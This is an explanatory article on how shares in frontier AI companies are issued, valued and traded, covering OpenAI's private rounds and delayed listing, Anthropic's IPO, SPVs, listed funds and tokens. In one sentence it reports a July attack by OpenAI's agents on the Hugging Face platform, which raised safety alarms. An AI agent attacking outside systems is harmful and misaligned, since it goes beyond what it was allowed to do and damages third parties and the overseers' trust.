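# Markets for shares in frontier AI companies: trading, valuation and the pricing of AI risk

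## How shares in an AI company are issued, traded and priced

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on part of what the company pays out, usually a vote on certain company matters, and something to sell. Frontier AI companies, which develop AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, issue shares to raise money, as other firms do. They need a great deal of it for chips, data centres, electricity and researchers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had raised more than $185 billion between its founding in 2015 and June 2026 and was still not close to a profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*.

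Until 2026, OpenAI and its closest American rivals, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX), raised their money from private investors. SpaceX then listed on the stock market in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, while OpenAI postponed its listing. The public could now buy shares in SpaceX and Anthropic directly, and trading set a minute-by-minute price for companies whose technology might transform the economy and, according to some of the people building it, might end in catastrophe. How much such a price can reveal about those prospects depends on how it is formed.

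### One share, from the first sale to the exchange

A company issues shares by creating them and selling them to investors. In a private funding round, it negotiates with a small group of investors over how much they will invest and the price per share. US law lets a company skip the registration required for a public offering if it sells only to certain kinds of buyer, chiefly "accredited investors", as defined by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. According to the SEC's *Accredited Investors*, an individual can qualify by earning more than $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 with a spouse or partner) and expecting to do so again this year, by having a net worth above $1 million excluding their home, or by holding one of three securities licences. The reasoning is that such people can look after themselves or bear the loss, so the company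 doesn't have to give them specific disclosures. Accredited investors may lawfully buy the shares, but the company still chooses whom to sell to.

The SEC may let more people qualify as accredited investors. On 30 September 2026 it asked for public comment on accepting more credentials, including those of accountants and chartered financial analysts, and on accepting anyone who passes a new exam (SEC, 2026). Anyone aged 18 or over could sit the exam, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor*. The request for comment did not itself change the rule.

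A private company's shares get a new price only when it raises money again. According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, Anthropic's investors paid $5.61 a share in March 2025, $14.10 that September, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May, adjusted for a later share split. These four prices span fourteen months, and each was more than 80 percent higher than the one before.

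A shareholder who wants cash can sell existing shares in a secondary sale, from which the company receives nothing. Shareholders can't freely sell to the public, because US law treats these shares as restricted securities, which holders may resell without registration only under certain conditions. Private companies also commonly reserve a right to block transfers. The company therefore often organises the sale itself through a tender offer, inviting holders to sell a limited number of shares at one fixed price to buyers it has approved. Anthropic arranged a tender offer in April 2026 at the February price, according to Protos. Anyone who sold in it received less than half of what investors paid for an equivalent share the next month.

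Between such events, the share price can only be estimated. Anthropic's board valued the company's shares at about $71.43 each on 30 September 2026, a figure Protos calculated from a footnote about donated stock. Nine days later, Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for unlisted shares, gave an indicative price of $85.10, and neither figure came from an open auction.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, whose main part is a prospectus describing the business and its risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed their first drafts confidentially. SEC staff then check whether the disclosure appears complete. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* stresses that they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. Meanwhile, the underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, ask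 their clients how many shares they would buy and at what price. The banks compile the answers into an order book and use it to recommend an offer price to the company, which sets the final price.

The banks usually earn a percentage of the money raised, which gives them a reason to want a high price. But they also have to sell every share to clients they will want to sell to again, and those clients like a discount. If the price jumps on the first day of trading, the clients have gained and the company has probably sold too cheaply. Most of the shares go to mutual funds, pension funds, hedge funds and wealthy individuals. The typical individual investor buys later, on the exchange, at the market price.

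The owner of the share we have been following may register it for sale in the IPO, in which case the owner receives the money instead of the company. Most large offerings consist entirely of new shares, but existing holders supplied about 2.4 percent of the shares in Anthropic's, based on the numbers announced in Anthropic (2026). Once trading starts, anyone with a brokerage account may buy shares, and trades between buyers and sellers determine the price, whereas the company set the offer price. Underwriters may buy shares in the first days to support the market price, which can fall well below the offer price when they stop.

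### Why a headline valuation is not a market price

In June 2026, newspapers reported valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. Such figures are post-money valuations, which include the money raised in the latest round. They are calculated by multiplying the price per share in that round by the total number of shares in the company, not just those sold in the round.

The company has 980 million shares, and investors in its last round paid $20 a share. It now issues 20 million new shares at $50, so the buyers pay $1 billion for 2 percent of the company. Applying the $50 price to all one billion shares gives a valuation of $50 billion. The implied value of the 980 million old shares has risen from $19.6 billion to $49 billion because of a $1 billion purchase, although nobody has sold any of them.

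A company's stock-market value is calculated the same way as a private valuation, by multiplying the latest share price by the total number of shares, including those whose owners would never sell at that price. But on an exchange, thousands of buyers and sellers update the price all day, and people who think it is too high can trade on that view. In a private round, a handful of buyers who like the company set the price once. Sceptics stay out, so the price doesn't reflect their views.

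A second problem is that new shares often differ from old ones. Founders and employees mostly hold common shares, while investors in private rounds usually get preferred shares, which carry extra rights. Preferred shareholders often have the right to get their money back before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or shuts down. They can also convert to common shares when that pays better.

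Give the 20 million new shares that right, and suppose the buyers foresee the following outcomes (leaving time aside).

| Outcome | Chance | Each preferred share gets | Each common share gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sells for $100 billion | 25% | $100 | $100 |
| Company sells for $10 billion | 50% | $50 | $9.18 |
| Company fails, nothing left | 25% | $0 | $0 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | $50 | $29.59 |

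So $50 is a fair price for the preferred share, and the common share is worth less than $30. At their proper values, all the shares together are worth $30 billion. The headline valuation overstates this by two thirds, even though no one has lied or miscalculated.

Real companies show the same gap. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used the financial terms in legal filings to value each class of share separately at 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48 percent above fair value, and 14 companies were reported at more than double their fair value. The 48 percent figure does not necessarily apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the sample predates their large rounds and the gap depends on the share terms and the likelihood of middling outcomes. When investors think a company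 will almost certainly either succeed spectacularly or fail completely, the right to be repaid first is worth little. Preferred shares usually convert to common shares at an IPO, which mostly removes the gap.

### Liquidity, float, lock-up and dilution

A share is liquid if its owner can sell it quickly without pushing the price down much. Unlike shares in a large listed company, shares in a private one are illiquid, and a buyer who may be unable to sell for years will normally want to pay less. Anthropic's board therefore applied a "discount for lack of marketability" when it valued the company's shares before the IPO. The size of the discount is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what the same share would fetch on the same day if it were easy to sell.

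The free float is the part of a company's shares that can actually be traded. In the first days after an IPO it is generally just the shares sold in the offering, and a small float can raise the price. Suppose a hundred people would each buy one share, and their valuations are spread evenly from $1 to $100. If ten shares are on sale, the ten most optimistic buyers take them and the price settles around $90. If fifty are on sale, it settles around $50, though nobody has changed their mind. Pessimists could lower the price by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less, but a small float leaves few shares to borrow. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006) modelled this in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*. In their model, buyers pay even more than they themselves think the share is worth, because they expect to resell it to someone more optimistic.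 As the float grows, the model's bubble, trading volume and price swings all shrink, which fits the record of internet stocks. The result depends on limits to short selling, so it should apply less to a stock that pessimists can easily borrow.

A lock-up is an agreement that bars existing holders from selling for a set time after the IPO, typically 180 days. Without one, founders, employees and early investors with large gains could all sell in the first week. The SEC warns that the price may fall significantly when a lock-up ends and many shares become available for sale at once. A fall at that point is a little odd, since the prospectus gives the terms and traders can sell beforehand, but they cannot know how much the insiders will sell. In a model by Hong and colleagues, investors bet on the amount of insider selling, and prices drop on the expiry date. A lock-up can also end in stages,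 as Anthropic's does, with releases that start on the first trading day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

A fully diluted count includes the shares outstanding plus those that options, stock awards and convertible securities would create. AI companies pay staff heavily in such awards, so the choice of count matters. If our invented company has promised its employees another 150 million shares, then at $50 a share it is worth $50 billion undiluted and $57.5 billion fully diluted. At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion undiluted and $1.5 trillion fully diluted, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. It is easy to compare one company's diluted value with another's undiluted value by mistake.

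### What a share is worth

All of this concerns how a price arises. What the price ought to be is a separate matter, and the standard rule is short. A share is worth the sum of the payments its holder can expect, each marked down for the wait and for the risk. If C₁ is the expected payment in one year, C₂ in two, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate of marking down, then

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

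"Expected" here means averaged over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Analysts usually forecast a company's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) for some years, then estimate a single "terminal value" for everything after that. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) states the rule in this form and lists what the forecast must cover for a company that sells AI models: the cost of running the models, competition, departing customers, and whether the firm can keep its prices up. Because the valuation depends on all of these, two analysts who agree on next year's revenue can still reach very different values.

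The discount rate does a surprising amount of the work. Take a profit of $10 billion that arrives in ten years. At 8 percent a year it is worth 10/1.08¹⁰ = $4.63 billion today. At 12 percent it is worth $3.22 billion, or 30 percent less. The same change takes under 4 percent off a profit due next year. And for a growing company the effect is stronger still, because most of the value lies beyond year ten. Let the $10 billion arrive in year eleven and grow by 3 percent a year for ever. The whole stream is worth about $93 billion today at 8 percent and about $36 billion at 12. Nothing about the company has changed between those two figures. Yet no one can look up the right rate for a frontier AI company, and reasonable people could defend either. (The rate also depends on whether the payments arrive in good times or bad, a point that economists handle by pricing each state of the world separately.)

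A high price can therefore have several causes. Investors may expect large profits, apply a low discount rate, or value business lines that do not yet exist. They may also expect to resell at a higher price. Economists call only the last of these a bubble, and even a bubble can be internally consistent. Wang and Chen write the price as a fundamental part plus a bubble part. In the simplest case, the bubble part must grow at the required rate of return for as long as it lasts. If that rate is 10 percent, a bubble part of $20 today must become $22 next year, or nobody would hold the share at that price.

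Any measure of the gap between a share's price and its fundamental value depends on an estimate of the fundamental value. Wang and Chen, following the economist Eugene Fama, point out that when a share looks overpriced, the market may be wrong or the analyst's model may have left something out. They would suspect a bubble only if the gap persisted and grew, and was accompanied by explosive price movements, extreme sentiment and weak revenue. That seems right, though it means a single day's price is weak evidence about whether there is a bubble.

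Each case raises the same three questions: who can buy and sell, what profits a buyer must expect to pay this much, and whether the price includes the risk of catastrophe. A price that a few approved investors agreed on in a closed round should be read differently from one that sceptics could trade against. If a company pays out nothing for ten years and its shareholders want a return of 10 percent a year, its shares must be worth 2.6 times today's price at the end, and an analyst can ask what profits would support that value. A 2 percent chance each year that a disaster wipes out the company takes 18 percent off the value of a profit ten years away, about the same as raising the discount rate from 8 to 10.2 percent. Analysts may include this risk or leave it out, and readers cannot tell which from the share price alone. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so a disaster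 that harms only other people lowers the price only to the extent that it reduces what the company later pays its owners.

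## OpenAI: private funding rounds and a postponed listing

OpenAI has never been listed on a stock exchange, so each of its valuations comes from a deal between investors and the company or its staff. Between early 2024 and November 2026, these valuations rose from about $86 billion to $1.25 trillion. Four of the six deals below raised new money for the company, and the other two were secondary sales by staff.

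| Date | Valuation | What happened | Main buyers | Did OpenAI confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about $86 billion | Secondary sale by staff | Thrive Capital and others | No, press reports |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | New money, $6.6 billion | Thrive, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank | Yes |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | New money, up to $40 billion | SoftBank and others | Yes |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Secondary sale by staff, about $6.6 billion | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price | No, press reports |
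| March 2026 | $852 billion | New money, $122 billion promised | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, many funds, individuals | Yes |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | New money, about $11 billion so far | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, investors from the United Arab Emirates | No, it declined to comment |

### Promised money and paid money

OpenAI's 2025 funding round drew strong demand at a $300 billion valuation, almost double that of the previous October. OpenAI announced that investors would put in $40 billion (Fortune, 2025), though only $10 billion was available immediately. When the company raised another $8.3 billion that August, investors sought five times that amount, and many early backers were annoyed at how little they got (Fortune, 2025).

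The March 2026 round was far larger and is harder to interpret. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, or $730 billion without the new money. The valuation had risen 46 percent since October if the new money is excluded, and 70 percent if it is included.

Some of the committed money is conditional. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the headline is in Singapore dollars) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's commitment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can). Without that $35 billion, the same share price would imply a valuation of $817 billion.

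About two thirds of the promised $122 billion came from Amazon, which sells OpenAI computing power, and Nvidia, which makes the chips. A supplier can afford to pay more for a share than a pension fund can, because some of the money comes back to it as sales. Other investors lack this reason to accept the price, but that doesn't mean the price was wrong.

Some of OpenAI's backers had doubts within weeks of the March round. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that buying in the round made sense only if they assumed an IPO valuation of at least $1.2 trillion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors*. That would be a gain of 41 percent on the $852 billion valuation, before any dilution. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, responded by pointing to the round's record size, which shows only that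 there were enough buyers.

### Shares for the clients of three banks

A little over $3 billion of the March money came from individuals, a first for OpenAI. They were clients of three "very large banks" and bought their shares in a private placement (a sale to selected buyers without a public offering), according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). *OpenAI will reserve portion of IPO shares for retail investors*, a summary of an interview Friar gave to the broadcaster CNBC, names the banks as JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI had aimed to raise $1 billion from the placement, which was the largest the banks had ever done.

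These buyers were a narrower group than the "retail investors" described in headlines. An individual had to be a client of one of the three banks, and US law generally limits such placements to accredited investors, who must pass the income, wealth or licence tests described earlier. Someone with an ordinary brokerage account and a few thousand dollars could not take part. OpenAI pointed such people to several ARK Invest funds that would hold its shares, and a trade in unauthorized vehicles and tokens had also developed. Those who bought through the banks did so without a public prospectus and can't freely resell their shares.

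The $3 billion was about 2.5 percent of the round and a third of one percent of the company. It mattered more as a sign of demand, since wealthy individuals in March wanted three times what OpenAI had planned to sell them.

### The round that was hard to fill

In late September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. CNBC soon reported the same amount but a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*. Adding the new money to CNBC's figure gives only $1.28 trillion, so the two outlets had heard different terms. By 31 October OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn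 as investors pull back*.

The first part of the round closed on 6 November. OpenAI had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg story in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Bloomberg's sources expected the rest within weeks, bringing the total to as much as $20 billion. Reuters also reported $11 billion, and two investors told it that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. CNBC, however, put the amount raised at $15 billion.

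Nearly four weeks later, the round was still open. The Financial Times reported on 1 December, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. According to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), one financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy clients were interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Others complained that they couldn't see enough of the company's finances.

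The lower target and lower valuation are well supported, since Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times each had their own sources reporting that the round had shrunk. The complaints and pressure are less certain because the other December articles repeat the Financial Times report, and one adviser's clients are a small sample. Still, $11 billion against an original target of $30 billion is a poor result for a company that had turned investors away fifteen months earlier.

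OpenAI's finances give sceptics some support. In the third quarter it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share awards to staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Including the awards gives the $13.5 billion loss that the Financial Times reported. On that basis, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. The first $11 billion of the new round roughly matched the quarter's adjusted loss.

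In September OpenAI also told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month before, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

OpenAI responded by pointing to its growth. It said annualised revenue rose 70 percent in the third quarter and the number of business customers doubled, and it forecast that revenue would rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. Much of the valuation depends on that forecast. At $1.25 trillion, an investor pays about 36 times 2026 revenue but only 12 times the revenue forecast for 2027, or 18 times if revenue doubles instead of tripling.

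On a stock market, weak demand lowers the share price until buyers take every share on offer. In a private round, OpenAI could set a price and sell whatever it could at that price, so weak demand could reduce the amount raised as well as the valuation. The November round is therefore good evidence that some investors would buy about 1 percent of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but it is no evidence that OpenAI could have sold $30 billion of shares on those terms. Although the round was disappointing, its valuation was about 44 to 47 percent above March's, depending on whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money.

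### A filing that commits the company to nothing

OpenAI had meanwhile prepared to raise money through a public listing. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a short notice on its website, announced on 8 June that the company had "recently submitted a confidential S-1" and expected the news to leak. Some accounts date the submission to 22 May and others to 8 June, the day of the announcement. The notice doesn't give a submission date. The word "recently" would fit 22 May, but the company has not confirmed that date.

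Under this procedure, a company sends the SEC a draft registration statement that the public cannot see. SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it, a process that can repeat for months. The company may stop at any point, and it has not committed to selling shares or to a date or price. If it goes ahead, it must publish the registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, where executives and bankers present the offering to large investors.

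Until then, the accounts, risk factors, list of major shareholders and details of voting control stay private. OpenAI can say little because US law bars a company from offering shares to the public before it files a registration statement. The notice relies on Rule 135, an exception that allows a few basic facts about a planned offering.

The filing therefore gives OpenAI the option to list. OpenAI described it in much the same way, saying that it had not decided on timing, that it wanted to do things that were "likely easier as a private company", and that it could now go public sooner if that turned out best. Keeping the option open takes lawyers' and auditors' time, and the draft goes out of date. A listing after mid-February 2027 would normally need audited accounts for all of 2026. The filing did not help investors in the autumn round, because a confidential draft gives them no right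 to see anything, so they had to rely on what OpenAI chose to show them.

### Why there was no listing in 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview with Fortune on 11 September. "I would say not 2026," he said, adding that, given what was happening with safety, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He spoke of "meeting this moment of what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) and of how companies and governments could cooperate. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* reports that he also said in the interview that no one should accept a risk of around 10 percent that AI kills everyone before the decade is out.

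Altman has linked safety to the question of a stock listing. He defended OpenAI's awkward structure, in which a nonprofit sits above the for-profit company, because it lets the company make decisions that are "not obviously in the interest of our business" or its shareholders. Holding back a powerful model would be such a decision, and OpenAI made a similar one in 2026 when it paused some of its training. Public shareholders could punish the company for such decisions within minutes by selling their shares, and they might sue.

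But OpenAI already had about 230 investors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a listing need not remove the nonprofit's control. Anthropic also evidently judged its professed worry about safety to be compatible with going public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower AI development the day after Altman's interview, and the company listed two months later.

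The dates are a bigger problem for safety as the whole explanation. In June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, and the main consideration then was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its IPO and quickly tumbled. Markets were choppy in general, with the war in Iran pushing up oil prices. The Times report predates the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, which did much to raise the alarm about safety. This makes market conditions the best-supported explanation for the first move towards delay, even though OpenAI never gave it publicly. (The much larger fall in AI shares came in the autumn, after the decision, and can't have caused it.)

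The company's own statements give some support to the view that finances delayed the listing. In August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", perhaps earlier if "our business continues to inflect", presumably meaning faster growth. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would list when the business was ready. OpenAI would have had to disclose its quarterly losses in a prospectus, and the correction to annualised revenue came in the same month as his interview. But that timing is only circumstantial evidence. No one has reported that OpenAI delayed in order to hide its accounts, and Friar said the $122 billion raised in March gave it flexibility.

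The remaining explanation for the delay is that Anthropic listed first. Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, so TechCentral.ie cannot be right that Anthropic's listing caused the delay. But many people already expected Anthropic to list first, and OpenAI may have wanted to see how the market priced a close rival, though I know of no evidence that this influenced anyone at OpenAI. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's listing. If the investor is right, the listing made OpenAI's private round harder.

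I think OpenAI was already drifting towards a 2027 listing for market and business reasons, and the events of the summer ended any remaining chance of listing in 2026. Altman's stated reason may be sincere even if other reasons came first. Waiting also had a financial cost, because on the reported terms a listing would release Amazon's conditional $35 billion, which is more than OpenAI set out to raise in the whole autumn round. The company is now expected to list in the first half of 2027.

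## Funds, special-purpose vehicles and tokens that sold exposure before listing

Most people could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic while both companies were private, because they did not meet the legal requirements or because the companies chose other buyers. Intermediaries sold them claims whose value was supposed to follow the share price. These ranged from actual shareholdings recorded on the company's books to bets with a stranger about the price on the first day of trading. Sellers called nearly all of them "exposure", a term that does not specify what the buyer owns.

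### Secondary marketplaces and the company's veto

Forge and Hiive are marketplaces where employees and early backers of private companies look for buyers for their shares. A buyer can become a real shareholder this way, but only if the company cooperates. The seller must normally tell the company the buyer's identity, the number of shares and the price, according to *Anthropic's Warning to "Investors"*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. The company then has a right of first refusal, which gives it 30 to 60 days to buy the shares itself on the same terms. Anthropic's bylaws also require its board to approve every transfer.

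In a notice first published in February, Anthropic (2026) said that any sale of its stock "or any interest in Anthropic stock" without board approval is void, and that it will not recognise the buyer as a shareholder. It doesn't permit special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) to acquire its stock, and it tells readers to assume that any indirect offer is invalid. On 12 May it added the names of eight unauthorised firms, including Forge and Hiive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026). In a later version, Anthropic names only Unicorns Exchange and warns that removal from the list does not amount to approval. OpenAI had published its own policy the previous November, according to Protos' *Anthropic's non-existent blockchain shares are tripping up investors*.

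A "void" contract never legally existed, so the board can't approve it afterwards and a court can't enforce it, whereas a "voidable" one stands until one side cancels it. Suppose an employee took $5.61 a share in March 2025 and promised to hand the shares over after an IPO. At Anthropic's IPO price of $83, keeping the promise would cost the employee about $77 a share, and the employee could use the notice to argue that the promise isn't binding. The buyer might get the $5.61 back or might have to sue for it.

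Such restrictions let a company choose its owners and limit their number, which matters because US law generally makes a company publish regular accounts once it has 2,000 shareholders of record. But a transfer is not always void just because the company says it is. Under Delaware law, a restriction imposed after someone acquired shares needs that holder's agreement, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Some SPVs never acquire stock and instead sign a contract with an approved shareholder, who keeps the shares and promises to pass on the gains. Companies find these contracts nearly impossible to police, and a court might have to decide whether such a contract transfers an "interest" in the stock.

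### SPVs, and SPVs that hold other SPVs

In the simplest SPV, investors pool money in a new company or partnership, which buys a block of shares and appears on the AI company's books as a single holder. The investors own interests in the SPV, have no vote at the AI company, and receive whatever the SPV's manager passes on after fees. When shares are scarce, one SPV may buy an interest in another. Each manager then takes a fee, and an investor in the outer SPV may have no way to check what the inner one holds.

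Soon after Anthropic's February round, one manager offered Anthropic shares at a $350 billion valuation, to be acquired indirectly through another investor. The manager wanted a 10 percent management fee and 10 percent of any profit (the "carry"), according to The News International's *Investors keep pooling money to buy Anthropic shares despite ban*. Venture funds typically charge a 2 percent fee and 20 percent carry.

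The $350 billion matches Anthropic's valuation before the new money in the February round, when investors paid $25.91 a share. The table applies different fees to $100,000 invested at that price. It assumes each manager takes the management fee once, at the start, and carry on the profit above what investors paid in.

| How the investor bought | Value if the share stays at $25.91 | Value at the IPO price of $83 |
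|---|---|---|
| Directly, with no fees | $100,000 | $320,300 |
| One SPV charging 2% and 20% | $98,000 | $271,100 |
| One SPV charging 10% and 10% | $90,000 | $269,500 |
| Two SPVs, each charging 10% and 10% | $81,000 | $228,300 |

If the share price more than triples, the 10-and-10 SPV does almost as well as the conventional one, because its lower carry nearly offsets its higher fee. If the price stays flat, it does much worse. An investor in the double-layered version needs the share price to rise by about 25 percent to recover the original $100,000, and at the IPO price ends up with 29 percent less than a direct holder. If the managers charged the fee every year, returns would be lower.

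All of these figures assume that the shares exist and that someone will deliver them. Kelly Rodriques, the chief executive of Forge, called the layered deals "a nightmare" because they hide transactions from Anthropic and may leave investors with no stock. Soon afterwards, Anthropic added Forge to its list of unauthorised firms.

### What listed funds charged for a dollar of shares

A closed-end fund issues a fixed number of its own shares, invests the proceeds and lists the shares on an exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. The buyer owns part of the fund, not of the AI companies, and can't exchange the shares for a portion of the fund's holdings. The market price can therefore differ widely from net asset value (NAV), the estimated worth of the holdings per fund share. When an ordinary exchange-traded fund trades above its NAV, large traders deliver the underlying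 stocks to it, receive new fund shares and sell them, which pushes the price back down. Traders couldn't do this with Anthropic stock because they weren't able to buy it.

Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund listed in New York, held SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. Destiny Tech100 (2026) reported a net asset value (NAV) of $19.97 a share as of 31 December 2025. On 8 May 2026 the fund's shares closed at $54.60, up 21 percent in a day on reports about SpaceX's coming IPO, according to Primary Ignition's *DXYZ Stock Just Jumped 21% in a Single Day* (2026). Measured against the December NAV, a buyer at that price paid $2.73 for each dollar of underlying shares, a premium of 173 percent. If the premium disappeared, the holdings would have to gain 173 percent for the buyer to break even, before counting the fund's yearly expenses of 4.98 percent.

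The December valuation was four months old by then, so the true premium was probably smaller, but the valuation's age can explain only part of it. The fund's SpaceX positions were worth about $70 million at the end of the year, or 16 percent of the portfolio. If SpaceX had tripled in value since then, NAV would have risen by about $6.50, to $26.50, and the buyer would still have paid more than $2 per dollar of shares.

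NAV is also less reliable than it looks, because someone has to estimate the price of each private share. Protos' *Ripple was worth both $90.10 and $300 per share on September 30* (2026) reports that one American fund valued a share in Ripple, a private cryptocurrency company, at $90.10 on 30 September 2026, while another valued it at $300. The first fund used prices from secondary sales. The second kept the price from a company-run deal in March, even though it had since bought 160,000 more shares for about $100 each.

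Shares in the Destiny fund rose 150 percent in May on hopes for SpaceX, then lost the whole gain in the weeks before SpaceX began trading, according to etnet's *美股IPO｜Anthropic上市前哨戰升溫，交易員押注衍生期權* (2026). Something similar happened on a smaller scale in November.

| Date in 2026 | Destiny share price | Price per dollar of December 2025 NAV |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | $54.60 | $2.73 |
| 16 November, three days before Anthropic listed | about $26 | about $1.30 |
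| 20 November, the day after | $23.95 | $1.20 |

The May buyer had lost 56 percent by 20 November. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic's share price rose from $58.90 in its May funding round to $97.17 at its first close. Anthropic was only about 14 percent of the fund, and AI shares in general fell in the autumn, so the lost premium does not account for the whole decline. Still, one would expect a decline if buyers had been paying for access. That access was about to become free, so traders who knew the listing date had no reason to wait for it before selling. Destiny fell 4.8 percent on the day of Anthropic's debut, before the new stock had traded, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026).

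The $1.20 in the last row probably overstates the remaining premium, because Anthropic's rise in value should have lifted NAV since December. The fund may have been trading at a discount. The buyer at $23.95 was Saba Capital, a hedge fund that often buys into closed-end funds and presses for changes when price and NAV diverge, according to *Destiny Tech100 Aktie* (2026).

Saba's filings also suggest that some of the May buyers' money may have gone to existing shareholders through sales of new shares. Saba's 3.6 million shares made up 7.58 percent of the fund, which implies about 48 million shares in total, up from roughly 22 million at the end of 2025. Destiny had announced in February that it might sell up to $1 billion of new shares at market prices. If a fund with ten shares backed by $20 each sells ten more at $50, all twenty are then backed by $35 each, so the new buyers have transferred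 $15 per share to the existing shareholders. Jack Shannon, an analyst at Morningstar, had warned in 2024 that high premiums move money from late buyers to early ones.

The premium was even larger at the Fundrise Innovation Fund, whose largest holding was Anthropic. The fund listed on 19 March with a net asset value of $18.97 per share, and its price reached $575 within four trading sessions, or about $30 per dollar of net assets. A week after the listing, the short seller Citron publicly attacked the price, and the shares fell 49 percent in a day. They were still trading at about $130 on 1 April, according to InvestorPlace's *The VCX Frenzy Is a Warning for AI IPO Investors* (2026), so buyers were paying about $6.85 per dollar of net assets.

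Robinhood, the American brokerage, listed two funds of its own in 2026. The first, which began trading in March, invests in late-stage private companies. The second, which invests in very young start-ups, sold its shares at $25 and opened in August at $22.50, according to *Robinhood's Second Venture BDC Lists at a Discount* (2026). Buyers apparently would not pay extra for private companies in general, which suggests that the huge premiums elsewhere were for a few famous companies.

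ARK Invest's unlisted venture fund, which holds OpenAI and Anthropic, avoids a market premium, but its investors may be unable to sell when they want to. Lange (2026) reports in *ARK Invest CEO Democratizes Access to OpenAI and Anthropic Through Blockchain Fund* that ARK put the fund on the Ethereum blockchain in September without removing that limit. Cathie Wood, who runs ARK, has criticised Destiny's buyers for paying "a much higher price point" to trade daily. She sells a competing product, but the Destiny figures support her criticism.

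### Tokens and bets on the price

A token is an entry on a blockchain that people can trade like a cryptocurrency. PreStocks sold an Anthropic token that it advertised as backed one-for-one by "SPV exposure" to the shares. The holder therefore had a claim on an SPV interest, and the SPV did not have Anthropic's permission to pass its interest on. According to Protos, the token rose from $235 to $1,409 in the year before Anthropic named the eight firms, then fell 34 percent within hours of that update. OpenAI had raised the same objection in 2025, when it disowned tokens linked to it that Robinhood offered to European customers.

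At their peak, Anthropic-branded crypto products implied a valuation of well over $1 trillion for the company, almost three times the $380 billion of its February round. Private investors accepted $965 billion in Anthropic's next round, in May, and its IPO valued it at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted. The token buyers were roughly right about the company's value, but those whose tokens carried no enforceable claim gained little from it.

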